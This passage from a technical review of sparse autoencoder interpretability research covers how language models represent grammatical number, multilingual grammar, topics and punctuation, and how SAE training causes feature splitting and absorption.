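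The larger models have fewer relevant latents, even though their SAEs are larger, and each has one that dominates. In Llama 3.1 8B, the main latent has strengths of 0.88 and 0.96 in the two directions for subjects inside a relative clause, and 0.46 and 0.69 for subjects followed by one. This latent is probably the best candidate for a component dedicated to a grammatical category. But the strengths measure only its effect on the verb, not how many plural nouns activate it.

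In Pythia-70M, the plural is much easier to remove than to add. For subjects followed by a relative clause, the eight latents have strengths of 0.20 to 0.64 for making a plural sentence singular, but only 0.03 to 0.21 for the reverse. The removal strengths add up to 3.6, although 1 would be a complete switch, so the latents' separate effects can't simply add up. Perhaps the model predicts a plural verb only when several of them are active together. Some may also be near-duplicates. Solinsky and Pakhomov found pairs of grammatical-number latents in later layers that behaved almost identically, and they suspect that their SAEs split what should have been one latent.

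Nearly all the latents that track grammatical number in nouns have high activations on plurals and low activations on singulars. The researchers conclude that the models mark the plural and treat the singular as the default, much as linguists have argued that human languages do. A search for a dedicated "singular noun" component would therefore mostly fail, even though the models handle singular nouns well.

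Raising a latent can produce an effect that the latent doesn't have in ordinary text, as two latents further along the path to the verb show. One strongly promotes plural verbs when the researchers raise it at the end of a phrase like "The men that the dog sees". But in ordinary text, its value there follows the number of "dog", so the model doesn't use it to make the verb agree with "men".

The other latent promotes plural verbs only when there are words between the subject and the verb. After a plural subject, attention copies the latent to every word of a following relative clause, including words where it favors the wrong verb form. In "The boys that the mother …", the next verb should agree with "mother", but the latent makes a plural verb more likely. Removing the latent from "mother" made singular verbs more likely.

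The link between subject and verb was harder to isolate than number. Solinsky and Pakhomov expected to find latents for it in the query and key vectors, which determine how much attention one word pays to another. They trained an SAE on these vectors for an attention head that carries much of the plural information to the last word, then ablated its 1,024 latents one at a time. About 11.0% of the latents weakened the link by more than half when ablated, but so did 11.6% of random directions. The SAEs reconstructed the query and key vectors unusually well, so good reconstruction did not indicate useful latents.

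### The same latents in several languages

A latent that is active on plurals in several languages is unlikely to match just one particular word or ending. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for such latents in the middle layers of Llama 3 8B, trained mainly on English, and Aya-23-8B, built for 23 languages.

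For each language and category, such as number, gender or tense, the researchers trained a linear classifier to recognise the category from the model's activations, summed over the sentence. They then estimated how much each latent affected the classifier. A few latents accounted for most of the effect, while many others had weak effects, and the researchers kept the top 32.

The overlap in these latents between languages was up to 50%, measured as the number of shared latents divided by the number of distinct latents across the sets. At 50%, two languages with 32 latents each would share about 21. One latent was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. The overlap was similar in the two models, even though their training data differed.

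Ablating all the latents shared by at least two languages reduced the classifiers to near chance. In Llama 3, their average performance fell to 61%, and ablating only the most widely shared quarter of those latents lowered it to 64%. This is good evidence that a fairly small group of latents, though more than one, carries the information. But the test only measures classifier performance, and Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some latents with a large effect on it had less effect on the text the model generated.

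They therefore also tested single latents while the model translated sentences between English, French, German and Turkish. They picked the most interpretable latent for each category by hand and fixed its activation at a multiple of its usual maximum. This often changed the category, for example from a masculine to a feminine pronoun, and rarely affected the other categories they tracked. For some categories, changing one latent was often not enough, and some translations became nonsense.

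Different grammatical categories share some latents. On average, two values such as "past" and "plural" shared 13.9% of their multilingual latents, but "singular" and "masculine" shared 40.6%. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that many languages express these two together. The French pronoun "il", for example, is both masculine and singular, so a latent for the combination could be useful to the model.

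These results seem to conflict with a comparison by Jing and colleagues, who matched 24 linguistic features between English and Chinese and found more shared latents for semantics and pragmatics than for morphology and syntax. The difference may come from the languages, since Chinese has very little inflection for number, gender or tense. It may also come from the method, since Jing and colleagues compared latents that had passed their checks on minimal pairs, and only two of their 24 matches were morphological. Languages can evidently share grammatical latents, but the extent probably depends on how similar their grammars are.

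### Agreement in ordinary neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on agreement sentences of the same types to find a circuit, meaning a set of units sufficient to produce a behaviour. They found that a circuit made of the model's own neurons doesn't need to be much larger than one made of latents, so the small number of latents needed for agreement is not impressive.

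They scored each unit by its estimated effect on the choice of verb, kept the highest-scoring ones and fixed all the others at their average values. If *m* is the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect verb forms, the faithfulness of a circuit is:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full model}} - m_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $m_{\text{none}}$ is the result when every unit is set to its average. If the difference is 4.0 for the full model, 3.6 for the circuit and 0.2 for the fully ablated model, then faithfulness is (3.6 − 0.2) / (4.0 − 0.2), or 0.89. Completeness repeats the calculation with the circuit ablated and everything else intact, and it should be close to zero. This check is needed because a circuit could have high faithfulness even if the rest of the model contained a second copy of the same mechanism.

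About 200 MLP neurons gave nearly perfect results on both measures, and about 100 were enough to control the model's behaviour. The model has 14,336 MLP neurons in each of its 32 layers, so 200 is roughly 0.04% of the total. Circuits made of SAE latents were no smaller at the same quality, and further tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the conclusion.

Arora and colleagues give two reasons why neurons had looked worse in earlier comparisons. First, those comparisons used the MLP layer's output, after a matrix has mixed the neurons together, instead of the neurons' own activations. Like the residual stream, this output has no special coordinates, and circuits built from it were about 100 times larger than circuits built from the activations. Second, earlier work estimated each unit's effect with a noisier method, and a better one closed the remaining gap.

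If anything, the comparison favored the SAEs, because their circuits could include the part of the activation that the SAE did not reconstruct. Some of their faithfulness may therefore come from information that no latent represents.

The small size of the agreement circuit therefore seems to be a property of the model, not of the SAE, since researchers can find it with or without one. This doesn't mean that number has its own neuron, because none of the circuit's 200 neurons has to represent "plural" by itself. The count of 200 is also compatible with the two or three plural latents in Llama's embeddings, because those latents represent number on the subject noun, while the circuit covers everything from the subject to the choice of verb.

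SAEs could still be better at producing components that people can understand one at a time. Arora and colleagues say the benefit of SAEs over neurons is unknown because recent work on circuits has rarely compared the two. They also acknowledge that their circuits contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. In a separate task about state capitals, they found 257 important neurons and hand-picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions were particularly meaningful.

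## Do semantic topics spread across many components?

No single token marks a topic such as medicine. A medical article contains "patient" and "tumour", but also "the", "was" and many commas. A latent dedicated to medicine would have to be active on most of these tokens, or at least somewhere in nearly every medical passage. The semantic scores of Jing and colleagues are little help with such topics.

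Broad topics seem to spread over many latents, as the hypothesis predicts. But named entities and narrow subjects often have quite specific latents, and how much a topic spreads depends a good deal on how researchers train the SAE and how much text they look at together.

### Sparse probing

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a model's internal numbers. In sparse probing, the classifier gets only *k* latents, and the researcher checks how its accuracy changes as *k* grows. For the label "medicine", the procedure is:

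1. Average each latent's activation over medical tokens and over all other tokens, and keep the *k* latents with the largest difference.
2. Fit a logistic regression, which predicts the label from a weighted sum of those *k* activations.
3. Measure its accuracy on new text, and repeat with a larger *k*.

With a dedicated component, accuracy is already at its maximum at *k* = 1. With a spread feature, it keeps improving. The table gives the accuracy in three invented cases, on a test set in which half the tokens have the label:

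| Case | *k* = 1 | *k* = 5 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commas, with one perfect latent | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Medicine, with a perfect latent for each of ten equal branches | 0.55 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Medicine, with many independent latents that are each slightly higher on medical text (by 0.4 standard deviations) | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.81 |

Accuracy for medicine can rise as latents are added for several reasons. Each branch of medicine may have its own latent, in which case each latent is easy to interpret but covering the topic takes ten of them. Medical text may instead differ only slightly from other text in every latent, so that no single latent means "medicine". A feature that occupies several dimensions at once would also need more than one latent. Distinguishing these cases requires examining the latents themselves, since accuracy would rise in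 all of them.

### Subjects and parts of speech in the same SAE

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) used sparse probing to compare topics and grammar in the same SAEs. The SAEs had about 16,000 latents, with an average of 20 active per token, and were trained on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. The models were run on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects. Each token had three labels: the subject of the question (such as "professional medicine"), the question it came from, and its part of speech, assigned by an automatic tagger. Probes predicted these labels from 1, 5, 10, 20 or all of the latents.

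One design the researchers tested, the Matryoshka SAE, has to reconstruct each activation twice, once with a small group of latents and once with the full set. When they plotted its latent activations for Pythia, the tokens clustered clearly by part of speech but hardly at all by subject or question. In the probing tests, both the Matryoshka SAE and an ordinary one did clearly worse on subject and question than a new design, the Temporal SAE, which lost little or nothing on part of speech.

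The Temporal SAE is a Matryoshka SAE with an extra training loss. A fifth of its latents form a high-level group, and the loss is low when these latents have similar activations on neighbouring tokens. For a batch of *N* pairs of neighbouring tokens from different texts, let $z_t^{(i)}$ be the high-level activations on the later token of pair *i*, and let *s* be cosine similarity, which is 1 for activations in the same proportions and 0 for ones with no latents in common. The loss is then:

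$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log\frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)},z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_j \exp s\big(z_t^{(i)},z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)}$$

plus a matching term that starts from the earlier token of each pair. With three pairs, a token that has a similarity of 0.9 to its own neighbour and 0.1 to the other two contributes about 0.64. If the high-level latents were the same on every token of every text, all the similarities would be 1 and the contribution would rise to ln 3, or 1.10. The SAE therefore can't achieve a low loss with latents that are always on. It needs latents that stay on within a text and differ between texts.

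Some of the improvement is close to built in, since staying the same within a text and differing between texts is nearly the definition of the "which question" label. Bhalla and colleagues also trained variants of the Temporal SAE on Pythia. These are the changes in probe accuracy at *k* = 5, compared with the standard version:

| Variant | Subject | Question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare each token with a random recent one, not the previous one | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
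| Put half the latents in the high-level group, not a fifth | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| Replace the loss with a plain penalty on change between neighbours | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

Comparing more distant tokens made it much easier to tell which question a token came from, but no easier to tell the question's subject. So latents that identify a passage don't necessarily identify its topic. The contrastive loss does help with subjects too, though, as the last row shows. Every row uses the same language model, so a topic can look more or less spread out just because the SAE was trained differently.

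The Temporal SAE only partly separates different kinds of information. Subject and question are easier to read from its high-level group than from the rest, but part of speech is about equally easy to read from either. In the Matryoshka SAE, the small group contains nearly all the information about the three labels.

The paper also contains evidence against the other half of the hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues searched a public Matryoshka SAE for latents whose descriptions mention "the", and they list more than 50 that, by their account, activate specifically on that word. They don't report how much these latents overlap or how many occurrences each one covers. But if most of them do activate specifically on "the", this SAE divides the word even more finely than Cunningham and colleagues' SAE divided the apostrophe.

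### Latents with their own timescales

The Temporal SAE fixes in advance which latents should change slowly. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let training decide this separately for each latent. Every latent has a state *h*, which mixes its previous state with its activation *a* on the current token:

$$h_t = \lambda\,h_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\,a_t$$

The decoder reconstructs the model's activation from these states. If a latent's activation is 10 on one token and 0 on the next two, its states on those three tokens are 9, 0.9 and 0.09 when λ = 0.1, and 1, 0.9 and 0.81 when λ = 0.9. Training raises a latent's λ if carrying its state forward helps reconstruct the model's activations on later tokens.

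Most latents end up fast. In the examples for Gemma 2 2B, fast latents activate on "all of", on "In" at the start of a sentence, and on terms in quotation marks. The slowest 1% include latents for cosmology, ethnic conflict and the ecology of alpine soils. We would expect this pattern if grammar is local and topics are not, but the examples all come from latents with good automatic descriptions. Slow latents are harder to describe on average, scoring 0.79 against 0.89 for fast ones.

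To test what the latents reveal about subjects, Luo and colleagues joined segments of MMLU questions from five subjects and trained a probe to predict the current subject at each token. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is chance, for different shares of the 16,384 latents:

| Latents available to the probe | 1% | 10% | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, random latents | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
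| Ordinary SAE with activations averaged over recent tokens (λ = 0.9), random latents | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Persistent SAE, random latents | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Persistent SAE, slowest latents first | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The probe finds nearly as much information about the subject in the slowest 1% of latents as in the whole Persistent SAE. But 1% is 164 latents, or about 33 for each subject. Even the smallest share tested, 0.1%, is about 16 latents, so the experiment can't show whether one latent per subject would be enough.

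The second row is perhaps the most informative. Simply averaging an ordinary SAE's activations over recent tokens raises the AUC from 0.79 to 0.91 when the probe uses every latent, which is better than the Persistent SAE. The information was in the ordinary latents all along, but scattered over tokens as well as over latents. (The average is no substitute for the SAE in other respects, since it reconstructs the model's activations very poorly.)

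The slow latents also depend on accumulation. In one sequence of four sentences on four subjects, Luo and colleagues measured how similar the slow latents were on different tokens. The average similarity of individual tokens' activations was 0.17 within a subject and 0.14 between subjects, a gap of only 0.03. For the accumulated states, the gap was 0.57. Even the slow latents are not very slow in absolute terms. The highest λ among the published examples is 0.918, for the cosmology latent. At that rate, a single activation loses half its effect in about eight tokens, so the latent has to reactivate repeatedly to follow a topic through a long passage.

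A slow latent that tracks a passage's topic often activates on tokens with no obvious connection to that topic. Relative to how common each type of token is, fast latents are active more often on nouns, and slow latents on punctuation and conjunctions. This complicates the search for punctuation latents, because a latent that is mostly active on commas may carry information about the subject of the passage.

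Latents on the same topic tend to be active close together in a text. Luo and colleagues counted how often pairs of latents are active within 16 tokens of each other. They show three groups, for sports, clinical studies and family, whose members occur together far more often than expected by chance. They picked these groups as illustrations, so it is unclear how typical the groups are.

Luo and colleagues' results also cast some doubt on the Temporal SAE. Both papers measured how abruptly the latents change between tokens, with lower values for smoother latents. On Pythia, Bhalla and colleagues reported 0.09 for the high-level group and 0.17 for the rest, so the high-level latents were smoother, as intended. Luo and colleagues trained their own version and found the opposite pattern, with 0.18 for the high-level group and 0.11 for the rest. Both papers reported 0.10 and 0.15 on Gemma, so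 the method works there but may not be reliable on every model.

### A topic as a mixture of latents

Topic modelling, an older technique for sorting collections of documents by theme, assumes from the start that topics are spread. Its best-known method, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. Joh and Yu (2026), in *Beyond Top Words*, replaced the words with SAE latents. If $\theta_{d,t}$ is the share of topic *t* in document *d*, and $\beta_{t,f}$ is the weight of latent *f* in topic *t*, then the expected share of latent *f* in the document is:

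$$p(f \mid d) = \sum_t \theta_{d,t}\,\beta_{t,f}$$

They trained SAEs on document embeddings, in which a language model represents each document as one vector, and compared the resulting topics with categories people had assigned. On posts from 20 online discussion groups, the SAE topics had an F1 score of 0.68, against 0.58 for the best alternative. The gain was smaller on scientific abstracts (0.58 against 0.55), and on Reuters news stories, LDA with ordinary words did slightly better than the SAE (0.34 against 0.32).

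The topics matched the categories best when each document had 128 to 512 active latents, but the latents were easiest to label when each document had far fewer. In an SAE with 2,048 latents trained on the discussion posts, raising the number of active latents per document from 8 to 32 improved the F1 score from 0.56 to 0.66 but reduced the share of latents with a reliable label from 35% to 14%. Joh and Yu tested the labels by having a second language model predict activations from them, much as Cunningham and colleagues tested GPT-4's descriptions.

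They then kept only the latents with reliable labels and fitted the topics again. This generally made the topics worse, especially when the labels had to meet a stricter standard. Some information about a document's topic therefore seems to be in latents that are hard to label, as in the invented case where every latent is only slightly more active on medical text. But removing any latents also removes information, which may explain part of the drop.

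LDA is weak evidence that topics spread across many latents, because it would describe a topic as a weighted list of latents even if one were enough. The examples are stronger evidence. For a discussion group on miscellaneous politics, the method's topic combines latents about gun rights, sexuality, morality and civil liberties, which a language model summarised as "American culture wars". Using common words alone gave the name "Gun rights". The group has no single subject, so it would be surprising if one latent captured it.

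### Entities, narrow subjects and broad topics

The most famous counterexamples to spreading are in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, where Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. One latent activates strongly almost only on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Others respond to brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. The latents also respond to relevant images, although the SAEs' training data contained only text.

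To measure specificity, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text matched the proposed meaning for about 1,000 activations of each latent. It rated all the strong activations as highly consistent with that meaning. Weaker activations were less specific. For example, the bridge latent is weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks, and the transit latent is weakly active on instructions about which holes to put mechanical parts through.

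These results show good precision, but the researchers found sensitivity harder to measure, and it matters more for whether topics spread across many components. They also chose the four latents for their straightforward meanings, so the results can't show what share of topics have such a latent.

The four examples differ greatly in breadth. The Golden Gate Bridge is a named entity, and its name is a short string that recurs in much the same form, so it is easier to represent with one latent than a whole field is. Brain sciences is narrower than medicine but still a real test of whether one latent can represent a broad topic, since its latent covers neuroscience, cognitive science, psychology and some philosophy, with no single word in common.

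In *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, Shin and Kim (2026) found both kinds in sentence embeddings, which represent each sentence as one vector. They trained an SAE with 12,288 latents on the embeddings of 3.8 million Wikipedia sentences. One latent responds to the punk band the Ramones, one to descriptions of the places a disaster hit hardest, and one to industrial safety.

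Some latents, however, match the spelling of a name rather than a particular entity. One for "Ajax" responds to the football club, a warship and the Greek hero, and another groups "Rosetta" with "Rosemont". Latents can also overlap within a narrow subject. One responds to the critical reception of films and albums, and another to music reviews in particular.

Shin and Kim also set the industrial-safety latent to zero for a search about updated safety guidelines. The top result fell to ninth place, and sentences about regulations moved up. This is evidence that the latent affects the search, but from only one query. The labels are based on only the ten sentences that activate each latent most strongly. The median latent is active on roughly one sentence in 100,000, or about 38 in the whole collection. That rate is plausible for a latent that represents a band or a type of review, but far too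 low for one that represents a topic as broad as medicine.

Several of the latents that Bhalla and colleagues picked for another experiment concern medicine. Their Temporal SAE has separate latents for medical case reports, vaccines and the spread of cancer. A public Matryoshka SAE for the same model has one for "terms related to medical treatment and procedures", and others for tumours and for viruses. Medicine therefore seems more likely to have a latent for each branch than many faint ones, although a handful of chosen descriptions can't rule out either possibility.

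### From tokens to documents

Some studies may also find a single latent for a topic where others don't because some test single tokens and others test whole documents. In a single-token test, the latent has to be active on that token, even if it's a comma, while in a whole-document test it only has to be active somewhere in the document.

The difference can be large. Suppose a medicine latent is active on 5% of tokens in medical texts and 0.1% of tokens elsewhere, independently from token to token. As a detector of medical tokens, its recall is only 0.05. But the chance that it is active at least once in a medical passage of 100 tokens is

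$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.99$$

so at the level of passages its recall is nearly perfect. False positives accumulate in the same way, and the latent will be active in about 10% of other passages. Real activations aren't independent, but the example shows how one latent could fail a test on tokens and pass one on documents.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, represented each document by running it through Llama 3.3 70B and keeping each latent's highest activation on any token. To test whether the latents could recover film genres from descriptions, they looked for latents that were active in more descriptions of one genre than of the others. GPT-5 then compared the top five with the true genre, giving 1 for the same concept, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for an unrelated one. The average score was 0.75 for film genres and 0.8 in the same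 test on answers written in different tones.

Some matches are direct, such as a latent for the action genre, and others are indirect, such as a latent for "Q/A transition points in educational content" matched to an organised tone. So even a fairly broad concept like a genre can have a latent that is close to it in meaning. But the score is based on the latents' labels, so it doesn't measure how many films of the genre each latent covers. Jiang and colleagues note that the concepts people care about may be broader than individual latents.

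The number of latents a topic takes probably depends more on the topic's breadth than on the unit of text. Templeton and colleagues found specific latents for the Golden Gate Bridge and brain sciences even in an SAE that processes one token at a time. Joh and Yu needed many latents to describe broad categories even when each document was a single vector. The comparison is loose, because the studies also differ in their models, SAEs and labels. A cleaner test would run sparse probes for nested labels, such as "vaccines", "infectious disease" and "medicine", on tokens, sentences and documents from the same texts.

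## Why are some features isolated and others split?

Whether a linguistic feature gets its own latent depends partly on how the language model arranges its activations and partly on how researchers train the SAE. The sparsity penalty favours features that lie on one direction over features that vary along many, which may be one reason topics look more spread out than punctuation. But the penalty can also split features that the model represents as a unit, and a new training run may split them differently.

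### How the model arranges general and specific features

A model could represent a comma in a date with its own direction, or with the sum of a general punctuation direction and something extra. Park and colleagues previously found such sums for categories such as dog breeds. The vector for "corgi" is the vector for "dog" plus one that distinguishes corgis from other dogs, and the vectors that distinguish breeds lie in a small subspace.

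If punctuation works in the same way, the model has a general punctuation direction even when an SAE has no latent for it. An ordinary SAE is a flat list of latents, so it can't show that one latent is a special case of another. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each general latent its own small SAE that runs only when the general latent is active. In one example, a latent for marriage had sub-latents for engagement and divorce. This design reconstructed Gemma 2 2B's activations better than a TopK SAE did. That is some evidence that the hierarchy matches how the model represents features, although the extra sub-latents would probably have improved reconstruction anyway.

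The way a model arranges its activations can also make a clean latent impossible. Hindupur and colleagues showed that a single ReLU latent can isolate a feature only if a flat boundary separates it from the rest. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends this to groups of ReLU latents that must all be active together. Such a group can pick out a feature exactly only if no other activations lie between the feature's own. If date commas sat in the middle of the other punctuation marks, no such group, however large, could pick out "all punctuation except date commas".

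### Why a penalty favours a single direction

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, give a mathematical argument about what a sparsity penalty keeps. They wanted to know whether latents that seem to represent reasoning really do. Text with step-by-step reasoning often contains stock words such as "wait", while the rest of it varies a great deal in wording and structure. They model an activation as the sum of a fixed cue and a varying part:

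$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of the cue, and $g$ is a random mixture of $k-1$ other directions. The sparse code *z* minimises the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty:

$$\lVert h - Wz\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The directions are perpendicular, so each coefficient can be solved for separately. If $x_i$ is the activation's true coefficient on direction *i*, the solution is soft-thresholding, which moves every coefficient towards zero by λ/2 and removes those smaller than that:

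$$z_i = \text{sign}(x_i)\,\max\big(|x_i| - \lambda/2,\; 0\big)$$

The cue therefore loses only λ/2. For the varying part, the theorem limits the expected energy (the sum of the squared coefficients) that survives:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_{2:k}\rVert_2^2 \;\le\; b^2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

If λ and *b* stay the same, the limit falls exponentially as the number of directions grows. The theorem makes several assumptions:

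- All the directions are exactly perpendicular.
- The SAE already has a latent for every one of them, so it would reconstruct the activation perfectly without the penalty.
- The varying part is Gaussian, with a mean of zero and the same variance in every direction.
- The code is the exact minimum of the loss, not the output of a trained encoder, and its values can be negative.

Suppose that a pronoun lies on one direction with a coefficient of 3, and a topic lies on nine directions with a coefficient of 1 each. Both have an energy of 9, but soft-thresholding affects them very differently:

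| Threshold (λ/2) | Pronoun's energy kept | Topic's energy kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5² / 9 = 69% | 9 × 0.5² / 9 = 25% |
| 1 | 2² / 9 = 44% | 0% |

The contrast is sharper with equal coefficients than in the theorem, where some coefficients are large by chance. With Gaussian coefficients and the same average energy, the topic would keep about 42% at a threshold of 0.5 and 15% at a threshold of 1. If the same energy were spread over 100 directions, the topic would keep about 3% at a threshold of 0.5.

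TopK SAEs have a similar bias, even though they don't shrink coefficients. If the pronoun and the topic occur on the same token and *K* is 3, the SAE keeps the whole pronoun and two of the topic's nine directions. Ma and colleagues prove that for a fixed *K*, the share of the varying part that the SAE keeps approaches zero as the number of directions grows.

However, a topic could still have a single latent. If medical text always had a coefficient of 1 on the same nine directions, the SAE could learn a latent that points along their sum. The topic would then have one coefficient of 3 and keep 69%, like the pronoun. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the varying part has a mean of zero, so it applies to what varies within a topic, such as which disease a text is about. Anything that all medical text has in common would count as a cue. The theorem is therefore compatible with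 a latent for a whole field, like the one for brain sciences in Claude 3 Sonnet. The argument could also count against a latent for pronouns as a class, since pronouns differ in person, number and case.

Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of SAE training. In each of 22 settings, they took the 100 latents that differed most between reasoning and other text. For each latent, they inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate it into non-reasoning text. This activated 45% to 90% of the latents, depending on the setting. For the remaining latents, a language model wrote non-reasoning text that activated them and paraphrases of reasoning that didn't. The results are good evidence that a latent chosen for a complex behaviour often responds to surface cues, but weaker evidence that sparsity is the reason, because the settings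 differ in model, layer and dataset and don't isolate the effect of the sparsity penalty.

### Feature splitting

In feature splitting, a small SAE has one latent for a feature and a larger SAE has several narrower ones. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, measured splitting using the first letters of words, because the correct answer is always known. They trained sparse probes to recognise each letter from one latent, then two, and so on. They counted a feature as split if adding a latent raised the F1 score by more than a threshold, which Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, give as 0.03.

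In SAEs for Gemma 2, the score for words beginning with L rose sharply when the probe got a second latent, while the score for N hardly changed. These are features of exactly the same kind, so the difference between grammar and meaning can't explain why one is split and the other isn't. Splitting was more frequent in SAEs with fewer active latents per token. (Some researchers claim that decomposing a model's weights avoids splitting.)

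The four apostrophe latents that Cunningham and colleagues found look like one feature split by context. To confirm this, they would need to show that a smaller SAE has one latent for all four contexts.

### Feature absorption

In feature absorption, a general latent survives but stops being active on some of its cases. Suppose that a model represents every punctuation mark with direction *p*, and adds a perpendicular direction *d* when the mark is a comma in a date. An SAE has a punctuation latent with direction *p* and a date-comma latent with direction *d*. Absorption then proceeds as follows:

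1. At the start, a full stop activates only the punctuation latent, and a date comma activates both.
2. Training changes the direction of the date-comma latent to *p* + *d*, so this latent can reconstruct a date comma by itself.
3. The encoder of the punctuation latent acquires a negative weight on *d*. On a date comma, the contributions from *p* and *d* now cancel, and the punctuation latent stays off.
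4. The reconstruction is as accurate as before, but a date comma activates one latent instead of two.

The change lowers both L0 and L1 penalties. If *p* and *d* each have a strength of 1 and decoder directions have length 1, the L0 penalty for a date comma falls from 2 to 1, and the L1 penalty falls from 2 to about 1.41. Ma and colleagues point out that this differs from their own effect, because absorption requires one feature to be a special case of another.

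The punctuation latent would still have perfect precision. If 40 of 1,000 punctuation marks are date commas, its recall would also be high, at 0.96. But its errors are systematic because it misses the date commas, so ablating it would leave their punctuation information untouched. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script latent, which misses "al-" prefixes, may be a real example of this pattern.

To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues again used first letters. For each letter, they used a sparse probe to find the main latents and an ordinary linear probe to find the letter's direction in the model's activations. They then looked for words on which the main latents failed to detect the letter and another latent supplied the information. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a version called full absorption, in which the main latents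 must not activate at all and one other latent must account for at least 40% of the activation along the letter's direction.

Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, measured full absorption in Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 latents. They also tested a remedy, which replaces 30% of the tokens in the training text with "..." so that general and specific features occur together less regularly. They report a score out of 100 that is higher when there is less absorption, and the table shows 100 minus that score:

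| Active latents per token | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 13.9 | 8.4 | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| Pythia-160M, with masking | 11.5 | 6.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.2 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, with masking | 5.4 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 1.0 |

Allowing more active latents reduces absorption far more than masking does. On Gemma, masking makes absorption slightly worse at 80 and 160 active latents. The absorption rates are probably low compared with those of many other SAEs, because the Matryoshka design already reduces absorption and Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider SAEs. More training data may not reduce absorption. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues found in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) that SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens often had less absorption than ones trained on 500 million.

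A penalty can also have the opposite effect, so that a general latent replaces the specific ones. Suppose that *k* specific features are active at once, and each consists of a shared direction plus a part of its own with size α. Under an L0 penalty with weight λ, separate latents cost *k*λ and leave no error. A single shared latent costs λ and leaves an error of *k*α². The shared latent is therefore cheaper when

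$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan et al., 2026) derives this boundary and reports that it was accurate to within 15% in all 30 simulated settings. The paper also calls this merging "absorption", although here the general latent replaces the specific ones. With α = 0.5, the boundary is 0.5 for two specific features and about 0.28 for ten. With only one, it is infinite, so the general latent never replaces the specific one, as in the date-comma example. This could favour general latents for topics, because a medical passage may involve several medical subjects at once, whereas a token can be only one punctuation mark. That extension is speculative, since the result comes from simulated data.

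### Frequency and dictionary size

A frequent latent costs more under an L0 penalty than a rare one. But if both are equally useful whenever they are active, the frequent latent also removes more reconstruction error, in the same proportion. For a latent that is active on a share *p* of tokens and reduces the error by *e* each time, the net benefit is

$$p\,(e-\lambda)$$

A feature's frequency therefore affects how much a latent for it helps, but not whether it helps at all. When there are too few latents for every feature, the frequent features should get them first, which favours commas and pronouns over rare topics. Common features should also be the first to split, because their special cases are common too. That may be why Bhalla and colleagues found more than 50 latents for "the".

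*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) makes the argument about frequency more formal. Assuming that every activation is a sum of a few fixed "atomic" features, it proves that larger SAEs recover more of these features, starting with the most common. The theorem also covers general features with special cases, and predicts that a large enough SAE will have latents for both the general features and their special cases.

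They tested this on two embedding models, with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger one, so most latents don't simply split as the SAE grows. The general latent for words beginning with "a" disappeared and came back. The table gives the share of words with each prefix on which the best general latent was active:

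| Latents in the SAE | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

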